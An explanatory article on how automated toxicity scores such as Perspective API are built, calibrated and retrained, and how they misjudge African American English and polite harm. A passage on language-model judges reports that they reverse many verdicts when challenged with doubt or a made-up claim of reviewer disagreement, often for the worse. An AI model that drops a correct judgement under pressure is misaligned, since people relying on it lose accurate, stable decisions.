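# Why automated toxicity scores misjudge dialect, cultural context and non-Western ideas of harm

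## What is a toxicity score, and who uses one?

A toxicity score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that an automated system gives a text for how toxic it is. "Toxic" covers rudeness, insults, threats and hatred of a group, though systems differ on exactly what counts. News sites and social platforms use the scores to decide which comments to hold back. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use them to filter the text their models learn from and to check how often a finished model writes something offensive.

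For most of the past decade, toxicity scores usually came from Perspective API, a free service that other programs could call over the internet. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and will switch it off on 31 December 2026.

### From comments to a number

The best-documented method for building a toxicity scorer comes from a forerunner of Perspective. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) set out to find the personal attacks among 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. There were too many comments to read, so they paid people to label a small part and used the labels to train a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories.

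Even collecting the comments took judgement. Only about 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, too few to train a classifier on. The team therefore added 78,126 comments that blocked users had written around the time of their blocks, 16.9% of which were attacks. As a result, attacks were much more common in the training data than in the comments the classifier would later score.

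Wulczyn and colleagues then hired annotators, people who label texts to train or test a system, through a crowdsourcing site. They screened the annotators with a ten-question test and asked them whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. At least ten annotators judged each comment, and they agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other studies of online abuse had found similar levels of agreement.

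Suppose seven of the ten vote "attack". If the training target is set by majority rule, the comment is recorded as an attack. This discards the three dissenting votes and gives the comment the same label as one that all ten called an attack. The target can instead be the share of votes, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both, and using the share produced better classifiers, even for predicting the majority's verdict.

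During training the classifier takes in the comment, puts out a guess *ŷ*, and incurs a penalty for the distance between guess and target. For the seven-out-of-ten comment the penalty is

$$H = -\left[\,0.7\ln \hat{y} + 0.3\ln(1-\hat{y})\,\right]$$

The penalty is lowest, about 0.61, when the guess is exactly 0.7. A guess of 0.95 gives a penalty of 0.93. Training adjusts the model's internal weights over many thousands of comments to reduce the total penalty, which moves the guesses toward the vote shares. The model can then score a comment that no one has labelled. Wulczyn and colleagues interpret this score as the predicted share of annotators who would call the comment an attack.

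Their classifier used only the text, broken into words or short runs of characters. They left out the author's past behaviour and the surrounding discussion so that anyone could test the model by typing in examples, and it could run on sites other than Wikipedia.

Perspective followed this pattern. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews, documentation and public code to work out how it operated. They describe at least ten crowd workers rating each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, much larger operation, with a single model for many languages and 38 million labelled training records that skewed heavily toward English. The model processes the raw bytes of a text instead of using a fixed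 list of words, which helps with misspellings and emoji.

The meaning of a toxicity score is disputed. Jigsaw's documentation, as Rieder and Skop quote it, treats the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. So it doesn't measure severity, and a mildly rude comment that everyone recognises as rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject even the likelihood interpretation. They point out that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real forum resembles. Even if a score of 0.7 meant exactly a 70% chance of toxicity on that set, it would mean a chance of about 17% on a forum where 8% of comments are toxic (odds of 7 to 3 multiplied by 8 to 92). It is safer to treat the scores as a ranking and choose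 a cut-off for each task.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The threshold is the score above which a text counts as toxic. Training does not set it, and researchers have mostly picked values between 0.5 and 0.7, often without giving a reason. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, the manual for an add-on to news sites' comment sections, gives a default of 0.8.

Any threshold will misclassify some texts. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had people label 1.8 million comments from online forums, and 8% were labeled toxic. The table below applies that proportion to 1,000 texts. The split between flagged and unflagged texts is invented for illustration.

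| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Harmful texts | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate, which measures over-flagging, is the share of harmless texts that the system flags, here 46 out of 920, or 5%. The miss rate, which measures under-protection, is the share of harmful texts that the system fails to flag, here 20 out of 80, or 25%. Because harmless texts are so much more common, even a 5% false positive rate means that 46 of the 106 flagged texts, or 43%, are harmless. Raising the threshold would flag fewer harmless texts but miss more harmful ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. A classifier could avoid this trade-off only if it ranked every harmful text above every harmless one.

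Overall rates can also hide what happens to a minority of writers. If 100 of the 920 harmless texts come from one community, and 15 of the 46 wrongly flagged texts are theirs, that community's false positive rate is 15%, while everyone else's is under 4%. Borkan and colleagues describe how such a gap arises. If a classifier gives consistently higher scores to comments that mention one group, a threshold that suits other comments will wrongly flag harmless ones about that group. The same happens when a classifier gives higher scores to the way a group writes.

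### The rise and closure of Perspective API

Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate campaign, a wave of harassment in the video-game world, had tried to silence. The staff concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and they built this idea into their definition of toxicity. At the launch in February 2017, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a ...", according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Critics have since found many faults with this definition, but Jigsaw kept it nearly word for word.

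The first test partners were *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and Wikipedia. Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw had already worked with the *Times* and Wikipedia for months, which gave it hundreds of thousands of comments to train on. The *Times* also shared 16 million comments that its own moderators had handled since 2007. Jigsaw used these to build a separate set of models, including one that predicted whether a *Times* moderator would reject a comment. Rieder and Skop note that other news outlets went on to use that model, so the newspaper's standards for a good discussion spread to sites that had never debated them.

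Outsiders soon found that harmless comments containing words like "gay" or "black" got high scores because those words appeared so often in abuse in the training data. Jigsaw added harmless text containing a list of such words and retrained the model. Borkan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Jigsaw, tested the result on simple made-up sentences, comparing harmless ones containing "homosexual" with toxic ones that did not mention the group. The first version of the model scored the harmless sentence lower only 43% of the time, worse than chance, while the sixth version did so 91% of the time. On real comments, the improvement was clear for short ones but slight overall.

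Adoption continued despite this. Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021, and the service eventually covered 18 languages.

Jigsaw originally built Perspective for moderating comments. Some sites used its scores to sort the queue for human moderators, and the Spanish newspaper *El País* used them to warn commenters before they posted. Jigsaw advised against moderating by score alone, since the models would always make some mistakes. The Coral add-on still rejected comments above its threshold by default, though it also warned the writer.

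Developers of language models also use toxicity scores in two ways, which Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product for Perspective, described in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. They can score the text they plan to train on and remove some of what scores high, though she warned that it is easy to remove too much. They can also use scores to test the finished model. The standard method was RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington. It consists of half-finished sentences that tend to provoke offensive endings. The model completes them, and Perspective scores the completions. Vasserman named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that had used the benchmark.

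Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases and followed up citations, and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| What the paper did with Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared it with other detection systems | 83 |
| Evaluated language models with it | 61 |
| Measured online discourse with it, in social science | 50 |
| Filtered training data with it | 29 |
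| Criticised or examined the tool itself | 18 |

In 140 of the 241, Perspective was the measuring instrument, so any error in its scores went into the finding. The count covers only research and leaves out the newsrooms and platforms that sent most of the traffic.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites new challenges and lower demand for this kind of standalone tool as the reasons for closing Perspective, and offers no help with migration. After the end of December, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new text or repeat an old measurement. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 data sets to preserve a partial record.

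### What is taking its place

The closest substitute is Detoxify, an open-source classifier that anyone can download and run. Its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it applies Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, in seven languages. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is another free online service, which takes text and images. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists 13 fixed categories, such as harassment and hate, each with a flag and a score. Developers decide what to do with the result. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI can change the model behind the service without changing its name, a problem that also helped make Perspective awkward for research.

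A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced another and explains how it differs from older classifiers. An older classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of examples that people labeled under it, so its definition of toxicity is fixed once training ends. A guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy along with the text to judge each time it runs, and returns a label and its reasoning.

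If a forum that uses an older classifier decided to allow swearing, its owners would need new labels that mark swearing as harmless, and would then have to retrain the classifier. With a guard model, they could add a sentence to the policy instead. They would still have to test whether the model applies that sentence evenly across dialects and languages.

A guard model outputs words, but developers can turn its answer into a score between 0 and 1 by using the probability it assigned to "unsafe" rather than "safe". They then have to choose a threshold again, and that choice affects the two error rates.

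OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the newer model is slow and costly to run on everything a platform carries. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that deserve a closer look. Hartmann and colleagues add that a written policy shifts the choice of definition to whoever writes the policy, and that people track their prompts no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

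A language-model judge is a general language model, without specialised training, that someone prompts to rate a text, for instance with a description of toxicity and an instruction to answer from 0 to 1. It is the easiest option to set up. The rating can depend on the model, its settings and the exact wording of the prompt, which are easy to leave undocumented. Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to disclose the settings and the prompt.

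### Dialect, and the case against the scores

All of these systems judge writing, and people write different varieties of English. In linguistics, a dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and usage. The standard English of schools and newspapers is also a dialect, though it has more prestige than the rest. African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE), is a rule-governed variety that many, though not all, Black Americans speak. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working now. Speakers can shorten "she is tired" to "she tired", but they can't drop the "is" from "I know how tired she is". Someone who knows only standard English may hear mistakes in these sentences, and a classifier trained on little AAE, or on AAE mostly labeled "toxic", may also misjudge them.

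Critics argue that toxicity scores encode the norms of the people who built and labelled the systems. They say the scores are too high for dialects such as AAE and for talk within a group, where members may use an old slur for one another with affection. They also say the scores are too low for politely worded hostility and for abuse in languages the systems handle poorly. Another criticism is that the scores treat harm as one rude message upsetting one reader, an idea that people elsewhere in the world may not share and that leaves out disadvantage institutions produce without offensive words. Critics add that the errors compound when developers use the same scores to select a model's training data and then to grade the model.

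## Does the score measure harm?

People have to infer toxicity from the words of a comment and the reactions of readers. Like intelligence and social class, it can't be measured directly, as height can. Social scientists judge measures of such concepts by their construct validity, the degree to which they capture what their makers say they measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this idea to automated systems in *Measurement and Fairness*, and they stress that validity comes in degrees and needs several kinds of evidence.

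One of their examples comes from American healthcare. Hospitals wanted to offer extra support to the patients with the greatest care needs. Need is hard to observe, so the software they used predicted each patient's future costs instead. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with similar needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra support were Black, although Black Americans' poorer average health would suggest a high share. The software could have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong patients. Similarly, a toxicity classifier can predict its annotators' labels very well and still fail to measure harm.

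Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, break measurement into steps. The first step is to identify a background concept, the various things people mean by a word. The people designing the measure then narrow this to an explicit definition that states what will count as evidence. Next, they build an instrument, such as a classifier together with the instructions for its annotators, and apply it to texts to get measurements.

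Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A team might define it as a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and count how often each one appears. People with disabilities might then object that the list omits calling them "inspirational", a pattern they know well. Better engineering can't fix that omission, because the fault is in the definition. Wallach and colleagues separate the steps partly so that people without technical training can argue about the definition. They find that AI developers often go straight from the loose concept to the instrument, leaving annotators to supply their own definition.

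### What Jigsaw defined and what annotators labelled

Jigsaw did publish a definition, which ties toxicity to people leaving a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues examined Perspective using the framework above and found problems at each step.

Perspective's definition of toxicity assumes that toxic comments drive people away. In a field experiment, removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Other studies found that hostility toward the opposing group was the best predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic Twitter conversations had larger reply trees. These findings don't fully refute the definition, because a comment can drive away its target but attract a dozen people who want to argue, so that total activity rises. However, such a comment is toxic for some readers and not for others, and Perspective returned one score for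 all of them.

Perspective also learned from labels that don't match its public definition. Under that definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make someone leave. The annotators' instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, listed the same kinds of rudeness but joined them to the second condition with "or otherwise", so one condition was enough. Suppose someone on a football forum greets a goal with a string of swear words and nobody minds. The comment isn't toxic under the public definition, but an annotator who finds swearing rude could follow the instructions exactly and label it toxic.

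Annotators also didn't see the surrounding conversation, so they had little basis for predicting whether anyone would leave it and probably leaned toward judging the wording. Their votes reflected both real disagreements and mistakes. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 comments from one of Jigsaw's public competitions and found that five annotations per comment were enough to begin distinguishing disagreements from mistakes.

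Perspective also offered scores for threats, insults, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity. Jigsaw defined each in one sentence but never explained how they related to toxicity or whether together they covered it. Hartmann and colleagues found papers that used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that toxicity is different from both. Hate speech targets people for characteristics such as race or religion, so "you idiot" can be toxic without being hateful. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long post that ended in a threat could get a low score. Its documentation didn't mention this limit.

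### Is a score of 0.9 a probability?

Published accounts contradict each other about what a Perspective score means. According to a passage from Perspective's documentation that a user posted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 meant that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. A Jigsaw engineer quoted in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* said that the scores "already represent probabilities". Nogara, Pierri and colleagues write in *Toxic Bias* (2023) that the score has no meaning in absolute terms.

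A score is calibrated if it matches how often comments are toxic, so that 90% of comments scoring 0.9 are toxic. Whether a score is calibrated depends on which comments are counted. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on the half-toxic, half-harmless set that Jigsaw used to normalise them. Among comments scoring 0.9, toxic ones would outnumber harmless ones by 9 to 1. Since the set contained equal numbers of each, a toxic comment would be nine times as likely as a harmless one to get this score.

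Now take a forum where 2% of posts are toxic. Before anyone looks at a score, the odds that a post is toxic are 2 to 98. Multiplying by the evidence from the score gives

$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{2}{98}=\frac{18}{98}, \qquad \frac{18}{18+98}\approx 0.16$$

Suppose that out of 10,000 posts, 200 are toxic and 9,800 are harmless. If 9% of the toxic posts and 1% of the harmless ones score around 0.9, then 18 toxic posts and 98 harmless ones get that score. A post that scores around 0.9 therefore has about a 16% chance of being toxic.

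The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The score of 0.9 is accurate on the half-toxic set.
- People apply the same yes-or-no standard of toxicity to that set and to the forum.
- Toxic posts on the forum get the same spread of scores as toxic comments in the set, and likewise for harmless ones.

The last of these is the least certain. On a forum where friends routinely swear at each other, more harmless posts would score 0.9 and the true figure would be below 16%. It would be higher where abuse is unusually blatant.

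This largely explains the contradiction, since the scores can be calibrated on the half-toxic set but not on real forums. A site could correct the scores for its own use by labelling a sample of its posts and checking what share of the posts at each score are toxic.

The claim about 8 out of 10 people is separate, because it concerns how many readers object to a comment. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. The share of readers who object therefore depends on who the readers are, and a single score can't show that.

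### Retraining without notice

A measure should also produce the same result twice if the thing it measures hasn't changed, which Jacobs and Wallach call test-retest reliability. Their example is a New York teacher whom an automated system rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A toxicity score ought to pass this test more easily than a teacher rating, since a stored text doesn't change.

For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark of half-finished sentences, with Perspective in February 2023. The benchmark's published Perspective scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% net fall, though these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the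 other way. The benchmark was built from 25,000 full sentences in each quarter of the scale, but after rescoring the top quarter held only about 5,000.

The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a widely used public benchmark, had ranked 37 models partly by how often Perspective scored their output as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output, 13 models got a new value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, although its text had not changed. Most of the other shifts were small, and the least toxic models stayed near the top.

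Papers on making models less toxic had a worse problem, because they often copied the scores of older methods from earlier publications. Newer versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, so a new method could look better than an old one just because it was scored later. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored one such method, UDDIA, together with its rivals, only months after it had been accepted for publication. It compared less well with them than originally reported.

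Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain. Slurs and coded language change, and earlier versions had penalised harmless mentions of gay or Black people. Some of the fall in scores may well be an improvement. But users had no version number to cite and no list of changes, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. Outsiders therefore could not tell improvement from drift.

In earlier work cited by Nogara and colleagues, reordering a sentence or switching it from active to passive could also change its score significantly, even though the meaning stayed the same.

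### Rudeness and harm

A comment is rude when its wording breaks some group's rules of politeness. Harm is what happens to people, such as fear, humiliation or being shut out. Rudeness and harm often occur together, so a detector of rude wording catches a lot of abuse. But either can occur without the other, as these invented comments show.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | "Get out of our country, you vermin, or we'll come to your house." | "Holy shit, that was the best bloody goal I've ever seen." |
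| Polite | "I'm sure they mean well, but people of that faith shouldn't be teaching children." | "Thank you. The second link is broken, by the way." |

A score that tracks rudeness will get the threat and the broken link right, but it will tend to flag the football fan and pass the remark about teachers. Social scientists check for this problem by testing discriminant validity, which is whether a measure stays distinct from related concepts. Wallach and colleagues suggest looking at texts that are hostile without demeaning any group. If a measure of demeaning text gives those texts high scores, it is partly measuring hostility.

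There is evidence of both kinds of error. The makers of Detoxify, the open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, warn that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", as quoted by Hartmann and colleagues. On polite harm, Nogara and colleagues describe a study in which adding well-known antisemitic code words to German Telegram messages substantially lowered Perspective's scores. Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins, in *Critical Perspectives*, collected toxic language that detectors had previously missed and found that Perspective had serious shortcomings in several of their categories. Annotators can label such material when asked. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) gathered labels for condescension, dismissiveness and unfair generalisations about groups, none of which requires a rude word.

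Perspective had trouble even with incivility, which is much closer to rudeness. Hartmann and colleagues report a test on tweets by members of the US Congress that human coders had marked as civil or uncivil. Perspective's best F1 was 0.33. F1 combines two numbers. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged texts that really are uncivil, and recall, *R*, is the share of uncivil texts that the system flags (1 minus the miss rate):

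$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect system has an F1 of 1. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that precision and recall are both one third, so two out of three flags are wrong and the system misses two out of three uncivil tweets. The researchers tried every threshold, so a different one would not have helped. F1 also tends to fall when the target category is rare, so it is risky to compare this figure with results from other datasets.

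*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) reached a similar result with broadcasts. People who rated a month of three American news programmes found significant differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective couldn't reliably tell them apart. Its scores were noisy across the range from civil to borderline, where much political talk falls.

### The case for a cheap proxy

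The score can still be useful. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team that built Perspective, suggested using the score to help moderators choose what to review, readers choose what to read and writers reconsider a draft.

A rough ranking is useful for choosing what to review. In the earlier illustration, 80 of 1,000 texts were harmful, and the system flagged 106, of which 60 were harmful. A moderator with time to read 106 texts would find 60 harmful ones by reading the flagged texts, but only eight or nine by picking at random. Calibration hardly matters for this job. A harmless comment queued by mistake takes the moderator a few seconds to review, and its writer loses nothing if it stays up in the meantime.

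The alternatives weren't clearly better either. Despite their criticism of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues report that it outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in real-world tests, though it still did poorly. They also concede that Jigsaw published enough about its system for outsiders to document the failures. Nobody can check whether its closed competitors are as bad or worse.

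This is a good defence of a queue that a person reads, but not of a site that deletes posts by score or a paper that reports the score as its finding. Even in the queue, the politely worded remark about teachers may rank too low for the moderator to see it. A proxy that works on average can also fail one group badly, as healthcare costs did for Black patients. Whether toxicity scores fail speakers of some dialects in the same way is a separate question from how well they work overall.

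### Are language-model judges more stable?

Perspective is closing, so many researchers will turn to language-model judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same tests of validity and reliability to them.

A careful set-up can avoid some of Perspective's faults. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 (civil) to 3. The researchers printed their instructions in full, named the exact version of the model, set its randomness to zero, and withheld each politician's name, party and country. Anyone can dispute their definition or repeat the measurement for as long as OpenAI keeps that version running. But the researchers instructed the model to rate only the author's manner and to ignore whether a claim is true, so a calmly worded falsehood about a minority could score 0. This method is sensible for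 studying incivility but would be a poor way to study harm.

Language-model judges are also less consistent than fixed classifiers, which give the same text the same score every time. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks that included spotting toxic text. The researchers repeated the same request, added a string of random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, the models reversed or substantially changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts, depending on the model.

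Challenging the judges' verdicts had a much larger effect. A single challenge, such as mild doubt or a made-up claim that three reviewers disagreed, changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts on average but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When a second language model argued against the verdict for ten rounds, the judges reversed 69% of their yes-or-no verdicts on the toxicity items. On tasks with a known right answer, most changes were for the worse.

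The researchers chose texts that were likely to produce uncertain verdicts, so the rates for ordinary comments are probably lower. Most moderation systems also request a single verdict that nobody challenges, so the 2% to 9% range is more relevant. The higher figures would matter for a platform that let people appeal to the same judge, since a persistent writer could get a correct decision reversed.

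## How did dialect come to be scored as toxicity?

Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers of the dialect don't hear it as toxic. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used this pair to illustrate the problem in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, then looked for its cause in two widely used collections of labelled tweets. Jigsaw trained Perspective mainly on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, so the study shows how such a fault can arise but doesn't establish that Perspective's arose in exactly this way.

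### Collecting the tweets

Abuse is rare in random tweets, so researchers often search for it by keyword. For a 2017 dataset, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech words, and paid crowd workers to label them. The workers labeled 19,190 of the 24,783 tweets offensive, 1,430 hate speech and 4,163 neither. In 2018, Founta and colleagues built a dataset of about 100,000 tweets. They started from a random sample but added tweets that combined a Hatebase term with a negative tone.

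Such searches can bring in a disproportionate amount of AAE, as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. To identify tweets in AAE, they used a dialect detector that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. Blodgett and colleagues had matched 59 million tweets with census data on the neighbourhoods they came from. From this data, the model learned which words were typical of Black or white areas, then estimated how closely a tweet's wording fitted each pattern. Davidson and colleagues selected 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones, from users whose wording mostly fitted one pattern.

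The word "n\*gga", which many Black Americans use without hostility, appeared in about 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. A search for that word would return roughly 24,750 black-aligned tweets and 21,750 white-aligned ones, raising the black-aligned share from 7% of the two collections combined to 53% of the results. A dataset built from such searches contains plenty of AAE, but little of the everyday AAE that doesn't include the search terms.

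The searches also caught harmless tweets that used listed words in unrelated senses. Hatebase includes "yankees", "bird" and "charlie", so a remark about a baseball team could end up in the 2017 dataset. To the extent that such tweets were in white-aligned English, the dataset associated slurs more with AAE than with other English, even before annotators made any mistakes.

### Labelling the tweets

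Sap and colleagues ran the same dialect detector over both datasets. In the 2017 data, the correlation between a tweet's probability of being AAE and the label "offensive" was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with "hate speech" was close to zero (−0.06), so those annotators mostly treated the dialect as rude rather than hateful. In the 2018 data, the correlation between AAE and the label "abusive" was 0.35.

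Sap and colleagues tested whether a single word could explain the correlations by dropping all tweets containing a given word, one word at a time. Almost all the correlations held up. The exception was the label "hateful" in the 2018 data, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing "n\*gga" or its plural. This check can't rule out that several swear words together explain the correlations.

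A correlation also does not show that the annotators were wrong, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Separate groups of online workers rated whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw the dialect the software had inferred, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings per group.

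Sap and colleagues scored workers' answers as 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes". For AAE tweets, the mean rating of "offensive to anyone" was 0.55 when workers saw only the text and 0.44 when they also saw the dialect. Showing the author's likely race had the same effect. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect. Workers' ratings of how offensive they themselves found the tweets fell significantly only when they saw the author's likely race, from 0.33 to 0.25.

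The drop may not all come from better understanding. Sap and colleagues warn that people who want to seem unprejudiced may change their answers, and the instructions probably added to this pressure. They told workers that "n\*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, so some workers may just have followed that guidance. Such instructions might be good training for moderators who don't know what "his ass" means, but they make the drop weaker evidence that the original labels were wrong. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the study had no separate ratings from AAE speakers for comparison.

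In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked whether annotators' beliefs affect their labels. In one study, 641 American annotators rated the same 15 posts. In another, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The researchers also measured the annotators' political leaning and several attitudes, including "racist beliefs", meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities.

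Among the 641 annotators, those with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate posts hostile to Black people as much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). The results for AAE posts were much weaker. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating these posts as racist and no significant relationship with rating them as offensive. In the study of 571 posts, where AAE posts could also contain swearing or slurs, the link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings narrowly missed significance. Politics predicted ratings somewhat better in that study, with conservative annotators rating AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, especially posts containing "n\*gga".

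Later work cites *Annotators with Attitudes* as evidence that racist beliefs lead people to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), for example, mentions both this result and the one on anti-Black posts without giving the size of either, which makes the AAE finding look stronger than it was. Black and white annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes* also didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore have done little to improve the labels, although the 641 annotators saw only five AAE posts.

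### Training the classifier

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels it is trained on, including any mistakes in them. Sap and colleagues (2019) trained one classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets held back from training. They measured accuracy as the share of these tweets for which the classifier's label matched the annotators' label.

| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
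| Accuracy, 2017 data | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| False positive rate for "offensive", 2017 data | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Accuracy, 2018 data | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| False positive rate for "abusive", 2018 data | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifier trained on the 2017 data flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, five times the rate for white-aligned tweets. Yet it was more accurate on AAE. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in this dataset's test set toxic. A program that called every AAE tweet toxic would therefore have been about 97% accurate at separating toxic from harmless tweets, with a false positive rate of 100%. An engineer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked best for AAE.

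The shortage of harmless AAE tweets also makes the 46.3% figure less reliable. Xia and colleagues counted only 49 such tweets in their test set. They got a false positive rate of 38.3% with the same type of classifier, although they had selected the version with the fewest false positives during development. The 2018 data provide stronger evidence because about 29% of the AAE test tweets were labeled non-toxic. The false positive rate for AAE tweets was still almost six times the rate for white-aligned tweets.

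The classifier made the opposite error more often with white-aligned tweets. In the 2018 data, it passed as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of the AAE tweets with those labels.

Sap and colleagues next ran the classifiers on general collections of tweets without toxicity labels. Both classifiers labelled AAE tweets "offensive" or "abusive" about twice as often as white-aligned ones. The researchers also tested tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race, so they did not have to infer dialect from wording. For these tweets, the 2017 classifier's average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

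Davidson and colleagues found the same problem in five datasets, including the two above. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each and ran it on black-aligned and white-aligned tweets. Every classifier assigned at least one negative label significantly more often to the black-aligned tweets. The gap was widest for the classifier trained on the 2017 data, which labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets offensive, against 6.5% of white-aligned ones. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the datasets, but the classifier trained on it still labelled black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often (2.3% against 1.2%). The activists' knowledge of racism evidently didn't guarantee even-handed labels, though part of that gap could come from real differences in what people wrote.

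### Were the AAE tweets ruder?

Nobody had labelled the tweets in these general collections for toxicity, so a higher flagging rate counts as bias only if the two groups of tweets were equally toxic. Sap and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and say testing it would require a deep understanding of the norms around profane and toxic speech. Davidson and colleagues also admit they can't rule out real differences between their two collections.

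The false positive rates don't depend on this assumption, because they include only tweets that annotators had judged harmless. But harmless AAE tweets may contain more swearing than harmless white-aligned ones, and if so, even a classifier that responded to swear words but not to dialect would produce a gap.

The dialect detector adds to the uncertainty. It works from word frequencies, and annotators may dislike some of the words it associates with Black neighbourhoods. A tweet with more of those words would look both more toxic and more AAE. The detector also can't distinguish Black writers from people who aren't Black but imitate AAE online.

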